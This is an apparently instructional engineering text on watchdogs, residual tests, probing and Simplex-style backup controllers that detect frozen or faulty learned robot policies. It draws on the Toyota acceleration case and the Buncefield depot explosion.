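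The operating system used one bit of memory per task to record whether the task should run. If a hardware fault or software bug flipped Task X's bit, the task would stop, producing the frozen controller described earlier. The second task would keep reading the last angle Task X had written and hold the throttle there, whatever the driver did with the accelerator.

The computer had a watchdog, but the software kicked it from a timer interrupt, a signal from a hardware clock that makes the processor pause its work and run a short routine. The kicks therefore continued as long as the clock and processor worked, even with Task X dead. According to Koopman, the plaintiffs' other software expert, the watchdog could detect the death of only one task, which ran every millisecond. Toyota's software also checked for an overloaded processor, but he points out that a dead task reduces the load.

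Barr lists what happened after each task died, based on vehicle tests and the source code. In 15 of the 24 cases, the car failed to detect the death in at least one test. That count overstates the danger, since eight of those tasks only switched the spark in a single cylinder on or off, and their deaths would be unlikely to make a car speed up. For Task X, detection depended on the driver.

### The brake echo check

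A second chip in the engine computer monitored the main processor, partly through a *brake echo check*. The main processor received the brake pedal's state and echoed it back to the monitor chip, which compared the echo with its own record of the state. After Task X died, the echo stopped changing, so the two states differed when the driver next pressed or released the brake. About 0.2 seconds later, the monitor chip closed the throttle to idle, and about three seconds after that, it stalled the engine.

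The check therefore reacted only when the brake signal changed. In one test, engineers killed Task X while the cruise control was bringing the car back to a set speed of 68 miles an hour (109 kilometres an hour). The car went past 90 miles an hour (145 kilometres an hour) and kept accelerating for about 30 seconds, until the driver braked. In another test, the driver was pressing both pedals when Task X stopped. For more than 30 seconds no protection acted, and the check worked only after the driver had fully released the brake.

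Most people would not lift their foot off the brake in a car that won't slow down. Some drivers pump the pedal, but Koopman notes that pumping doesn't trigger the check unless the pedal comes all the way up. Pumping also uses up the vacuum that assists the brakes. He cites government measurements in which holding a car against a fully open throttle took an average of 175 pounds of force (780 newtons) on the pedal without vacuum, compared with 15 to 44 pounds with it.

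Barr argued that the monitor chip should have restarted the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. The chip already received the necessary signals and had enough spare memory, so he estimated the added cost per car at zero. He said the rule was consistent with E-Gas level 3, although comparing the pedals with the throttle is closer to what level 2 does.

His rule also relied on a quick restart, which at speed would cause only a brief drop in engine revolutions. A large learned policy takes longer to restart. One with 7 billion two-byte weights has to load 14 gigabytes, which takes seven seconds at 2 gigabytes per second. The warehouse robot would travel 10.5 metres in that time, so its watchdog should trip the machine first, and the policy should restart only once the machine is standing still.

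### What NASA found, and what the jury decided

NASA had examined Toyota's throttle electronics before the trial, in 2010 and 2011, at the request of the US road safety regulator. According to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation Appendix C*, the team diagrammed possible causes in nine areas, including the pedal, the software and the power supply, and then tested or analysed each one. It concentrated on failures that could open the throttle further without leaving a trouble code in the car's memory.

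The NASA team found no software fault that explained the reported accelerations, but it did find weaknesses, including a flaw in how tasks shared the processor and more than 7,000 violations of a common set of coding rules. The US transport secretary, Ray LaHood, went further than the evidence allowed when he announced that there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas". According to Koopman, NASA had limited time and information and did not clear the system. It did not analyse the monitor chip's software, and it wrongly described the 2005 model as having error-correcting memory.

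The Oklahoma jury decided against Toyota in October 2013. *On the Toyota UA Case and Liability* (Bagnara, 2021) quotes a news report that the jury awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family, and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" for the rights of others. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages, and soon began trying to settle about 300 other injury cases. It continued to deny that the throttle system was defective.

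Cummings (2017), in *Why every embedded software developer should care about the Toyota verdict*, argues that the jury reached the wrong verdict. His main objection concerns where the throttle was when Task X supposedly died. Bookout had already braked to leave the highway. If her foot was on the brake when Task X died, she must have already released the accelerator, and a working Task X would have set the throttle to idle within milliseconds. The throttle would have stayed there after the task died, and the brakes would have stopped the car. If her foot was still on the accelerator when Task X died, moving it to the brake would have triggered the echo check.

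Barr told the jury that the echo check was not completely reliable, but Cummings found no evidence for this in the trial record. The check had worked as designed in every test discussed there. Barr also offered a second theory, in which another memory fault had changed the stored throttle angle to a high value. Cummings replies that this would require two faults, and that nobody showed either had happened.

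Cummings also considers the criticism of Toyota's code subjective. Koopman had said that the ideal number of writeable global variables (data that any part of a program can change) is zero, and Toyota's million lines of code had about 10,000. Cummings counted at least 68 in 8,552 lines of software from Koopman's own research group, a density not far below Toyota's.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. The experts testified for the plaintiffs, and several car manufacturers hired Cummings's company after he reviewed the trial. One reply in *Koopman replies to concerns over Toyota UA case* (2017), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that Cummings in effect demands proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court need only decide which account is more probable. Even by that standard, the evidence about this particular crash looks thin. Barr said that he could not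 identify the specific defect with certainty, partly because restarting the car erases the traces.

The case against the watchdog is much stronger because it does not depend on what happened in Oklahoma. Kicks from a timer interrupt show only that the timer is running. Rare faults also become frequent in a large fleet. Koopman assumes one dangerous hardware fault per chip every five million hours and 430,000 Camrys each driven an hour a day, which gives about 31 such faults a year. Cummings disputes a similar estimate from the trial, but a maker of many thousands of robots would still be unwise to assume that a bit will never flip.

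### Slow or dead

Toyota's watchdog could fail to detect a dead task. A watchdog can also trip a controller that is still working but slow. Computer scientists have studied this problem in networks, where a computer waiting for a reply cannot distinguish a crash at the other end from a delayed message. If message delays have no upper limit, no amount of waiting can prove that the other computer has crashed.

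Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, gave this problem its standard form. Their *failure detector* is a component that keeps a list of computers it suspects have crashed, and it may be wrong. *Completeness* means that every crashed computer is eventually on the list permanently. *Accuracy* limits how often working computers appear on it. A detector can achieve completeness alone by suspecting every computer, or accuracy alone by suspecting none, so a real detector has to trade missed failures against false suspicions.

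They proved that computers can still agree on a decision when the detector makes many mistakes, as long as most of the computers work and the detector eventually stops suspecting at least one working computer. One way to build such a detector is to lengthen the timeout after every false suspicion until it exceeds the real delays.

A robot cannot use that method without a limit. If its timeout starts at 150 milliseconds and grows by 50 after each false alarm, the sixteenth alarm raises it to 950 milliseconds, which is longer than the 910 milliseconds the monitor has when a worker is two metres away. The timeout has to stay within the process safety time, even if this causes some spurious trips.

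Unlike a computer in a network, a shutdown path does not need to distinguish a crashed controller from a slow one. A robot that gets no new command for a second could hit someone in either case. If a machine can safely stand still, a false alarm therefore wastes some working time but does not make it less safe. A false alarm is more serious for a drone, because it can force the drone to land.

### Choosing the timeout

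The time budget sets the upper limit for the timeout, and normal variation in the controller's timing sets the lower limit. The warehouse robot's policy issues 20 commands a second, or 1,728,000 in a day of continuous work. If one cycle in a million is late and the monitor trips at the first late command, the robot makes about 1.7 spurious stops a day, and a fleet of 1,000 makes about 1,700.

The watchdog could wait for two late cycles in a row before stopping the robot. If late cycles were independent, the probability of two together would be one in a trillion, and a robot would stop spuriously about once in 1,600 years. The second column of the table shows these figures, and the third shows the figures if one late cycle in ten is followed by another.

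| Rule | Spurious stops if late cycles are independent | If one in ten is followed by another | Extra travel before the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip at the first late cycle | 1.7 a day | 1.7 a day | None |
| Two in a row | One in 1,600 years | One in 6 days | 7.5 cm |
| Three in a row | One in 1.6 billion years | One in 58 days | 15 cm |

The third column is more realistic because whatever delays one cycle usually lasts long enough to delay the next. Another program may be writing a large log file, the network may be congested, or the chip may have slowed because it is hot. A pause of 120 milliseconds blocks at least two commands in a row, so the rule of two doesn't filter it out.

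Engineers should therefore measure how long the pauses last, as well as how often they occur. They can record the gaps between commands during normal work, including busy shifts and hot days, and set the timeout above nearly all of them. To claim with 95% confidence that a spurious stop happens less than once a year per robot, they need three robot-years without one, by the same 3/T rule used for dangerous failures. A fleet of 1,000 robots collects that in a little over a day, but that period may not include a heatwave or a software update.

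For the warehouse robot, a timeout of 150 milliseconds after the last command looks reasonable. If the controller stops just after sending a command, the watchdog trips 150 milliseconds later, or after about 100 milliseconds if the next command was almost due. Both fit within the 0.20 seconds for detection that gave a stopping distance of 0.94 metres. If the recorded pauses are often longer than the timeout, it is usually better to find their cause or lower the robot's speed.

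### When a stalled model keeps sending commands

All these calculations assume that the policy computes each command just before sending it. Many recent robot policies instead compute a batch of future commands, called an *action chunk*, from one camera image. A small program stores the batch in a queue and passes the commands to the motors one by one. This makes the movements smoother and lets a large, slow model control a fast robot.

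The batches can be long compared with a watchdog's timeout. Nvidia's GR00T N1 (2025), a model for humanoid robots, takes about 64 milliseconds on a data-centre chip to produce a batch of 16 actions. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics (2025) takes about 250 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a batch, yet its robots receive 50 commands a second. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) used batches of 50 actions at 50 a second, so each batch could keep a robot moving for one second.

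If the model stalls just after delivering a batch, the queue keeps sending that batch's commands until it is empty. With 16 actions at the warehouse robot's 20 a second, the last command goes out after 0.75 seconds, and the 150-millisecond watchdog trips at 0.90. The model took 64 milliseconds to process the image behind the batch, so that image is 0.96 seconds old when the watchdog trips. Once the safety controller's logic and the braking are included, the robot needs 2.08 metres to stop and would hit a worker standing two metres ahead. With a batch of 50, the watchdog would trip only after 2.6 seconds, by which time the robot would have travelled 3.9 metres without braking.

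Software that bridges delays well makes a stall harder to notice. With Black and colleagues' method, the robot carries out one batch of actions while the model computes the next, and the method still worked well when they added delays of up to 200 milliseconds. This is useful in normal operation, but it makes smooth movement weak evidence that the model is keeping up.

The watchdog should therefore monitor the model's output before it enters the queue. Checking the age of the image behind each command is even better. The camera driver can timestamp every image at capture, the model can pass the timestamp on with each batch of commands, and the watchdog can trip when a command relies on an image older than a set limit.

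The limit depends on how much of each batch the robot uses. If the robot replaces each batch after eight commands, or 0.4 seconds, the oldest image in normal operation is about 0.46 seconds old. A limit of 0.5 seconds leaves a small margin for delays and gives a stopping distance of about 1.4 metres. Shorter batches would allow a tighter limit but require the model to run more often.

This check catches a stalled model even while the queue is full. But the capture time comes from the camera driver, and a faulty driver can attach the current time to an old picture.

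## Checking liveness with signals the controller does not produce

The controller's signals, including the camera driver's timestamps, come from software that may itself have failed. A well-formed command stream shows only that something is sending commands. To check whether the controller is still responding to the world, the monitor needs an *independent signal*, a measurement that the controller does not produce and cannot alter.

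In an empty aisle, a robot with a frozen camera sends the same commands as a healthy one, so a test that uses only the commands cannot distinguish them. The commands differ only when something in the aisle changes, such as when a worker steps out from behind a shelf. Even then, the monitor can detect that the commands should have changed only if it measures the aisle independently.

Small variations in the commands do not prove that the controller is receiving live data. A policy that draws its outputs at random can send slightly different commands from a single frozen image, and if old camera data replays in a loop, the commands vary as much as they did when the data was recorded. The command stream is still useful for checking liveness, but only when compared with a signal the controller does not produce.

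| Fault | Heartbeat | Command stream | Independent signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead model | Continues if another program sends it | Stops, repeats the last command or empties a queue | A laser scanner measures an obstacle getting closer, but the robot does not slow down or turn |
| Frozen camera image | Normal | Normal | The wheels turn, but the picture does not change |
| Stuck wheel sensor | Normal | Normal, or a growing correction | An inertial sensor registers braking, but the wheel reading stays the same |
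| Jammed wheel | Normal | Normal | The motor draws a high current, but the wheel does not turn |
| Replayed camera data | Normal | Normal and varied | The scanner's distances do not match the pictures |

### The stuck gauge at Buncefield

The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, in December 2005 began with a stuck level gauge. The depot had no learned controller, but its control room supervisors, much like a policy with a frozen camera, were relying on a reading that had stopped updating.

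On the evening of 10 December, unleaded petrol began flowing from a pipeline into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board put the flow at about 550 cubic metres an hour. A stock check that ended around 01:30 found nothing abnormal. From about 03:00 the gauge reading stayed the same while the tank continued to fill.

The gauging system had three high-level alarms, all set above the level at which the gauge had stuck, so none of them could sound. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulators' account of the causes, says the supervisors relied on these alarms to control filling. They had only one screen for the gauging system, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others.

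An independent high-level switch should then have closed the pipeline valves. It had a lever that testers could raise to simulate a full tank. The manufacturer also sold the switch for detecting low levels, which testers checked by lowering the lever, but lowering it on a high-level switch disabled the switch. A padlock was meant to hold the lever in the middle position between tests, but the installers apparently thought it was only to prevent tampering and did not fit it. A routine test could therefore leave the switch disabled, which is a problem for proof testing in general.

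The Board calculated that the tank was full at about 05:20, while the regulators later reported that petrol was spilling out by 05:37. The later time fits better with the regulators' estimate that over 250 cubic metres escaped. At the recorded flow rates, about 250 cubic metres would have escaped between 05:37 and the explosion at 06:01, compared with about 410 from 05:20. The vapour had spread into a cloud about 360 metres across, and a spark from the fire-water pump probably ignited it. The explosion and fire injured more than 40 people but killed no one, and the fire burned for five days.

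The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by *stowing* it (raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again) and sometimes called the maintenance contractor, who never properly identified the cause. Nobody entered these failures in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how frequent they were.

The supervisors also had no instrument that showed the flow in this pipeline. In theory they could have worked it out from how fast the tank was filling, but that rate would have come from the stuck gauge. Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Buncefield* (2025), an anniversary issue of a process safety journal, reports that the pipeline's control system, in turn, received no data on the tank level, and that the pipeline operators, who could have stopped the flow, could not see the depot. After a confused shift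 handover, the depot's own operators did not know that Tank 912 was filling.

### When a flat reading contradicts the inflow

CCPS's *Overfilling Tanks* (2006), a bulletin for factory workers, advises anyone who pumps material to "be sure you know where it is going". At Buncefield, a short calculation would have been enough. In the 140 minutes between 03:00 and 05:20, a flow of 550 cubic metres an hour delivers about 1,280 cubic metres. If the tank was 25 metres across, its surface area was about 491 square metres, and the level rose by

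550 / 491 = 1.12 metres an hour, or about 19 millimetres a minute

The width is assumed but plausible, since a tank that wide has to be about 12 metres tall to hold 6 million litres. Over the 140 minutes, the level would have risen by 2.6 metres while the reading stayed the same.

A flat reading contradicts the inflow once the expected rise is larger than any error that could hide it:

shortest window = largest possible level error / slowest expected rise

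Suppose gauge errors, ripples and temperature changes could together hide a 50-millimetre rise, and the true flow could be 20% below the stated one. The level should then rise by at least 15 millimetres a minute, so a flat reading becomes suspicious after 3.3 minutes. An alarm would have sounded before 03:04. At the stated flow, the level should rise by 28 centimetres in a quarter of an hour, and even a very cautious engineer who waited that long would have had two hours left to stop the flow.

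The window has to be longer when the tank fills more slowly. Another pipeline was filling a different tank that night at as little as 140 cubic metres an hour. In a tank of the same width, that flow raises the level by less than 5 millimetres a minute, so the window grows to about 13 minutes. The calculation must also include the outflow, because tanks at Buncefield could supply road tankers while they filled. If petrol leaves as fast as it arrives, a flat reading is correct.

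According to the Competent Authority, later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed. The installed version could compare a tank's movement with the one an operator had entered, but nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912 that night. Supervisors had also brought in a small alarm clock, which they sometimes used as a reminder that a tank was nearly full. The clock was crude, but it kept running when the gauge stuck.

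After the accident, the Buncefield Task Group's *Initial Recommendations* (2007) recommended that the sender and receiver in a pipeline transfer share the start and estimated completion times and report significant changes in flow. The receiver then has an expected filling time that does not come from its own gauge. Reports of flow changes matter too, because the flow into Tank 912 rose to about 890 cubic metres an hour in the last ten minutes and nobody told the supervisors.

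### Residual tests on a robot

The tank calculation is a simple *residual test*. The residual is the difference between a measured response and the one that physics predicts:

residual = measured response − predicted response

If the sensor works and the prediction is accurate, the residual stays near zero. In Tank 912, the residual would have grown by 19 millimetres every minute.

The warehouse robot's monitor can compare several measurements. *Encoders* count the turns of the wheels, the motor drives measure current (roughly proportional to the motors' torque), and an *inertial sensor* measures acceleration and rate of turn. Suppose the encoders show the right wheel moving at 1.5 metres per second and the left at 1.2, and the wheels are 0.6 metres apart. The robot should be turning at (1.5 − 1.2) / 0.6 = 0.5 radians per second, or about 29 degrees per second. If the inertial sensor registers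 no turn, an encoder is wrong, the wheels are slipping or the inertial sensor has failed. In any of these cases, the monitor no longer has a reliable measurement of the robot's motion and should stop the robot.

Motor current helps identify the fault. If the robot weighs 200 kilograms and friction slows it by 0.2 metres per second every second, the motors need about 40 newtons of force to hold a steady speed. A current that corresponds to 200 newtons while the encoders read zero suggests something is blocking the robot. If the robot starts from rest and the encoders soon read 1.5 metres per second, but the inertial sensor measures almost no acceleration, the wheels are probably spinning on a wet floor.

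A robot's acceleration is zero both when it stands still and when it moves in a straight line at a steady speed, so the inertial sensor cannot distinguish the two. It can therefore confirm the encoders only when the robot speeds up, brakes or turns.

These tests check only the motors and their sensors, so a frozen policy can pass all of them. If it sends "1.5 metres per second" and the wheels turn at that speed, the residual is zero. To test the camera, the monitor must compare the pictures with the robot's movement. When the robot drives, the shelves should move through the picture, and the distance the scanner measures to the wall ahead should shrink by 7.5 centimetres between commands. If the wheels turn and that distance shrinks but the picture stays the same, the camera has frozen.

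The monitor tests the policy itself by comparing its commands with the scene. Engineers must specify how a live controller should respond when the scene changes. For example, if the scanner detects an obstacle less than three metres ahead, the policy must command a lower speed or a turn within 0.2 seconds. If the monitor detects a policy failure that quickly, the robot needs 2.54 metres to avoid someone walking towards it, so three metres leaves a small margin, though not enough for an outstretched arm. The rule must accept every reasonable response, including steering around a pallet, so it will also accept some bad ones. It cannot test the policy while the aisle is empty.

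### Setting the threshold from noise

Residuals are never exactly zero because sensors are noisy and predictions are approximate. To set the threshold, engineers record the residual while the robot works normally and measure how widely it varies. Suppose the difference between commanded and measured speed has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.05 metres per second. The monitor checks it 20 times a second, or 1,728,000 times a day. If the noise follows the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve, the results are:

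| Threshold | False alarms per robot | Speed error detected 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations (0.15 m/s) | About 4,700 a day | 0.30 m/s |
| 4 standard deviations (0.20 m/s) | About 110 a day | 0.35 m/s |
| 5 standard deviations (0.25 m/s) | About 1 a day | 0.40 m/s |
| 6 standard deviations (0.30 m/s) | One in 290 days | 0.45 m/s |

The detectable error is larger than the threshold because noise can also hide a fault. A single check would miss an error exactly as large as the threshold half the time. Raising the threshold from five to six standard deviations seems worthwhile, since it reduces false alarms by a factor of about 290 and makes the test only slightly less sensitive.

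In practice, raising the threshold often helps less than this, because large disturbances are more common than the bell curve predicts. If a robot crosses 500 floor joints a day, and each produces a single reading that is off by 0.4 metres per second, it stops 500 times a day at any of these thresholds. Averaging four readings reduces the error from one such bump to 0.1 metres per second and, if the errors in successive readings are independent, halves the ordinary noise. Six standard deviations are then only 0.15 metres per second, and the test reliably detects an error of about 0.23. However, the monitor takes another 150 milliseconds to detect a sudden fault, during which the robot travels 22.5 centimetres.

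Engineers also have to allow for errors that go undetected. A robot that drives 0.225 metres per second too fast needs about 1.18 metres to stop instead of 0.94, so the scanner's zone should be at least 24 centimetres longer. A monitor that keeps recalibrating its prediction may adapt to a slowly growing fault, so engineers should limit how far it can adjust.

### When a signal does not change

An unchanging signal is weak evidence of a fault by itself. A tank gauge's reading should stay flat when no petrol is flowing, and a robot waiting at its charger should get almost the same picture for an hour.

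Real measurements rarely repeat exactly. A camera's electronics add noise, so two raw pictures of the same shelf differ in many pixels. The monitor can hash each picture, and two identical hashes in a row almost certainly mean that it has received the same picture twice. This test takes little computation, but compression can remove the noise and make a healthy camera look frozen. The test also fails to detect a driver that replays a loop of 50 old pictures, because each picture differs from the one before.

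Counters and timestamps are more direct. The camera adds one to a counter for every picture, so a repeated number reveals a repeated picture. The camera's hardware should write both values so that they do not depend on the driver software. A small counter with 256 values starts again after 12.8 seconds at 20 pictures a second, so a recording exactly 12.8 seconds old has the right numbers. Timestamps avoid this problem but need clocks that agree. If the camera's clock runs 100 milliseconds ahead of the monitor's, every picture looks 100 milliseconds newer than it is, which hides 15 centimetres of travel at 1.5 metres a second.

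Someone who deliberately replays old data can also give it new counters and timestamps. To prevent this, the camera can add a cryptographic code to each message, computed from the picture, the counter and a secret key. This takes computing time, and the company has to manage the keys for every camera it replaces. The code also can't show whether the lens is blocked, because a camera covered in mud still sends fresh, correctly numbered pictures with valid codes.

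### Test pulses on safety outputs

The shutdown path also relies on a signal that does not change. In a de-energise-to-trip design, the safety controller holds its output at, say, 24 volts while the robot is allowed to run. If the output's transistor fails in the "on" position, or the wire touches another 24-volt supply, the voltage still looks normal, and the fault appears only when the monitor commands a stop.

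Safety controllers briefly switch the output off, often for less than a millisecond, and check that the voltage drops. The relay is too slow to release in that time, so the robot keeps moving. With two channels, the controller sends the pulses at different times. If a pulse on the first channel also appears on the second, the two wires are touching.

Test pulses are inexpensive but have side effects. Fast electronics at the receiving end may treat a pulse as a real stop, which causes spurious trips. A filter prevents this but delays real stops by at least the length of the pulse. A long cable can store enough charge to hold the voltage up during the pulse, which makes a healthy output look faulty. The pulse tests only the electronics and wiring, not whether the relay's contacts will open or the brake will hold.

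### Small disturbances with an expected echo

Toyota's brake echo check could detect a dead task only when the driver moved the brake pedal. In *probing*, the monitor doesn't wait for such a change but makes a small one itself and checks for the expected response. Stowing the gauge at Buncefield similarly forced it to find the surface of the petrol again. If the supervisors had stowed it every half hour during a transfer, they would probably have discovered the false reading, but they used stowing to free the gauge when they already knew it was stuck.

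For the camera, the monitor could switch a small light at the edge of the picture on or off at random before each image, then check whether the images show the same pattern. A frozen picture has an even chance of matching each time, so it passes ten checks in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. At 20 pictures a second, ten checks take half a second. The robot would then stop within about 1.4 metres, well inside the two metres it has when a worker is standing ahead. This works like a question-and-answer watchdog, except that the question passes through the lens. A replayed recording also fails, because it contains an old pattern.

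The light can also reveal when a driver stamps an old image with the current time. If the policy's software crops the corner containing the light and sends it with each batch of commands, the monitor can tell the image's age from the pattern. The software must take the crop from the same memory that the network reads, or it may send a fresh crop while the network works on an old image. A correct pattern shows only that the image reached the policy's computer, not that the network used it sensibly. Bright sun or dirt can also hide the light and cause an unnecessary stop.

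To test the motors and wheel sensors, the monitor can add a slight wobble to the commanded speed and look for it in the encoder readings. If each reading has a noise of 0.05 metres per second, a wobble of 0.03 is too small to detect in a single reading. Over 200 readings, the noise in the estimated wobble falls to 0.005, which is low enough to detect the wobble clearly. But this takes ten seconds, in which the robot travels 15 metres. A wobble of 0.1 metres per second is equally clear after 0.9 seconds, but it may shake the load and wear out the gears. A faulty drive that reports the commanded speed as the measured speed would pass this test, so the monitor should also look for the wobble in the inertial sensor's readings.

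A frozen policy is harder to test for in an empty aisle because there is nothing for the policy to respond to. The operator could put a visible marker every 20 metres and train the policy to slow to 1.2 metres per second there. A magnet in the floor at each marker would trigger a separate sensor, which would signal the monitor that the robot is passing. If the robot doesn't slow down, the policy has failed the test. However, at 1.5 metres per second the robot takes about 13 seconds to travel between markers, and the monitor has only 0.91 seconds to detect a problem when a worker is two metres ahead. Markers can therefore reveal a policy that froze while nobody was near, but the scanner still has to protect a person who steps out between them. The policy might also respond to every marker and still fail to recognise a crouching worker.

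### Movement without progress

A controller can respond to its surroundings and still make no progress. The warehouse robot might circle the same block of shelves, or turn back and forth between two aisles because the policy scores them almost equally. Meanwhile, its wheels turn, its camera images change, and all its residuals stay small.

A *progress check* requires the robot to make a minimum amount of progress in a set time. For example, the remaining distance to the destination must fall by at least five metres every 30 seconds, unless the scanner shows something blocking the way. A healthy robot covers 45 metres in that time, so the limit is generous. The position should come from floor markers or beacons that the policy cannot alter, and the destination from the warehouse's order system.

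A policy can defeat this check by repeatedly choosing a new route, if each new route restarts the measurement. The monitor can catch this with a deadline for the whole job. For a 60-metre trip that takes 40 seconds at full speed, it might allow two minutes. A wandering robot is usually a nuisance rather than an immediate danger, so a category 2 stop and a call to a worker are enough when the deadline passes.

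A shield is software that sits between a policy and the motors and changes actions that would break a rule. Most shields enforce only safety rules. Research on *liveness shielding*, including work at MPI-SWS, aims to restore progress instead of stopping the machine. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that enforces safety rules and also steers the policy towards its goals.

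Their shield uses a map of the possible situations and the actions that lead from one to another. An algorithm marks the actions that the policy must never take, those it must eventually stop taking, and groups of actions from which it must keep choosing if it keeps returning to the same situation. The shield counts how often the policy has passed up such a group, and each time it raises the probability of the actions in that group. The count returns to zero when the policy takes one of them.

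Suppose the robot keeps reaching a junction where it has to turn right, but the policy gives "right" a probability of 2% and "left" 98%. Without a shield, it has an 82% chance of turning left ten times in a row. If the shield adds 0.1 to the weight of "right" after every wrong turn and divides each weight by their total to get the probabilities, this chance falls to about 2.4%. The shield also removes any action whose probability drops to a cut-off. With a cut-off of 1%, it removes "left" after 970 wrong turns.

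Anand and colleagues prove that a shielded policy reaches its goals from any starting situation in which they are achievable. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a gentle enough shield reduces the policy's original performance by as little as the designer wishes. An operator can change the shield's strength while the robot runs, for example to send it to a charger urgently when its battery is low. The researchers tested the method with a simulated robot on a grid, where the map of situations is exact. A warehouse full of people has no such map, although a map of its aisles and junctions might be enough for route choices.

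The guarantee sets no deadline, and the shield needs the robot's correct position. If the position reading freezes at the junction, the count keeps rising while the robot drives on, and the shield may push it to turn right, into a shelf.

Progress can also become impossible for reasons outside the policy's control. A robot's specification may assume that a fire door always opens again, and if the door stays shut, no shield can get the robot to the loading bay. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) proposes a shield that detects when such an assumption fails at runtime and rewrites its own specification, weakening the goals only when necessary. This makes sense for deliveries, since the robot can take its load to another bay. Relaxing the monitor's own deadline in the same way would be a bad idea,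 because a monitor that relaxes its limits whenever the robot fails to meet them would never stop the robot.

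## Limits that trigger a handover to a verified backup

A policy that responds on time can pass every liveness test and still steer a robot into a shelf, so the monitor also needs limits on what the machine may do. When the machine reaches one of those limits, something other than the policy has to take over. A braking routine is enough for the warehouse robot, but an aircraft or a two-legged robot needs a backup controller that can keep it flying or standing.

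### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* has three parts. The learned controller normally runs the machine. The backup controller does the same job more slowly or clumsily, or stops the machine, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify. The monitor checks the machine's state at short intervals and decides which controller's commands reach the actuators. The guard that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend works on the same principle.

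Lui Sha and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture in 1994. Its original purpose, according to *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2026), was to let engineers test complex new controllers on safety-critical machines. Other researchers soon used it to replace controllers while a machine was running.

Handing over to a verified backup suits neural networks because the monitor doesn't depend on how the learned controller works. Developers can retrain the warehouse robot's policy every month without verifying the braking routine again, as long as the brakes, the floor and the heaviest load stay the same.

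### The switching condition

A monitor that waits until the machine is in danger may hand over too late for the backup to help. Engineers therefore work out the *recoverable set*, which contains every state (position, speed, direction and so on) from which the backup can keep the machine safe. The learned controller may continue only if

every state the machine can reach before the next check takes effect is in the recoverable set.

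For the warehouse robot, suppose a shelf is 0.5 metres ahead. The robot travels for 0.25 seconds before its brakes act and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. By the stopping-distance formula, it can just stop in time if

0.25v + v²/4 = 0.5

which gives v = 1.0 metre per second. The monitor must act if the robot reaches that speed with half a metre to go. For any clear distance d, reaction time t and braking rate a, the limit is

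v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

The limit is 1.5 metres per second at 0.94 metres from the shelf, 1.0 at 0.5 metres and 0.31 at 0.1 metres.

This calculation assumes exact measurements, good brakes and a steady speed until the brakes act. The next table drops these assumptions one after another, keeping the scanner reading at 0.5 metres.

| What the engineer allows for | Highest speed reading before the monitor must act |
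|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 m/s |
| The scanner may read 10 cm too far | 0.86 m/s |
| The wheel sensors may also read 0.1 m/s too low | 0.76 m/s |
| The brakes may also manage only 1 m/s² | 0.58 m/s |
| The policy may also speed up by 1 m/s² until the brakes act | 0.36 m/s |

The last row follows from the words "every state the machine can reach". A faulty policy may accelerate the machine towards the shelf, which can add 0.25 metres per second to its speed in a quarter of a second. If the drive's own electronics limit acceleration near obstacles, the engineer can recover some of that margin.

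Engineers call a limit *conservative* if it stops the machine in situations that the backup could still have handled. The limit in the bottom row is nearly three times as strict as the one in the top row, so it will be conservative on most days, when the robot has good brakes and accurate sensors. A conservative limit can make a job impossible. If the robot has to dock 5 centimetres from a shelf and its scanner may overestimate distances by 10 centimetres, the monitor can't allow it to get that close at any speed. A more accurate short-range sensor would help, as would a soft bumper that makes very slow contact harmless.

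### Limits on measured quantities

The robot's limit uses distance and speed, which sensors can measure without information about the policy's planned actions. This matters even more when the controller is a language model, because designers might otherwise build a monitor that judges the model's text.

In January 2025, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York published a white paper on guardrails, the limits that developers place around AI models, which it called a growing trend in discussions of AI risk. For a drone flown by a language model, engineers could base one such limit on how close the drone is to a stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and it then loses much of its lift. In a banked turn, the wing has to produce more lift, so the drone stalls at a higher speed:

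stall speed in a level turn = stall speed in straight flight / √(cos of the bank angle)

Suppose a drone stalls at 12 metres per second in straight flight and is flying at 16. Its stall speed rises to 14.3 metres per second at a bank of 45 degrees and to 17 at 60 degrees, so it would stall at a bank of about 56 degrees. If it can roll by 60 degrees per second and the backup needs 0.25 seconds to respond, the bank can grow by another 15 degrees in that time. The monitor therefore has to act at about 41 degrees.

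A filter that reads the model's text would probably pass "turn left sharply to follow the river", which is safe at 25 metres per second but dangerous at 13. The monitor that measures airspeed and bank angle works the same way whatever the model writes, but it protects only against the stall. The drone can still hit a hillside while flying well above its stall speed. Engineers therefore need a separate limit for each kind of accident, and they can forget one.

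### Changing commands instead of switching

A *safety filter* lets the learned controller run and changes only its unsafe commands. Engineers usually build one with a *control barrier function*, a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter limits how fast h can fall, in proportion to its current value, so the machine approaches the boundary more slowly as it gets closer.

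If the warehouse robot has to stay half a metre from a shelf, h can be the remaining distance minus 0.5 metres. With a factor of 1 per second, the rule is

speed ≤ 1 × h

The robot may drive at up to 1.5 metres per second until it is two metres from the shelf, 1.0 metres per second when it is 1.5 metres away, and 0.5 metres per second when it is one metre away. If the policy commands 1.2 metres per second at a distance of 1.5 metres, the filter sends 1.0 metres per second instead. For machines with several motors, a small optimisation program finds the permitted command closest to the policy's.

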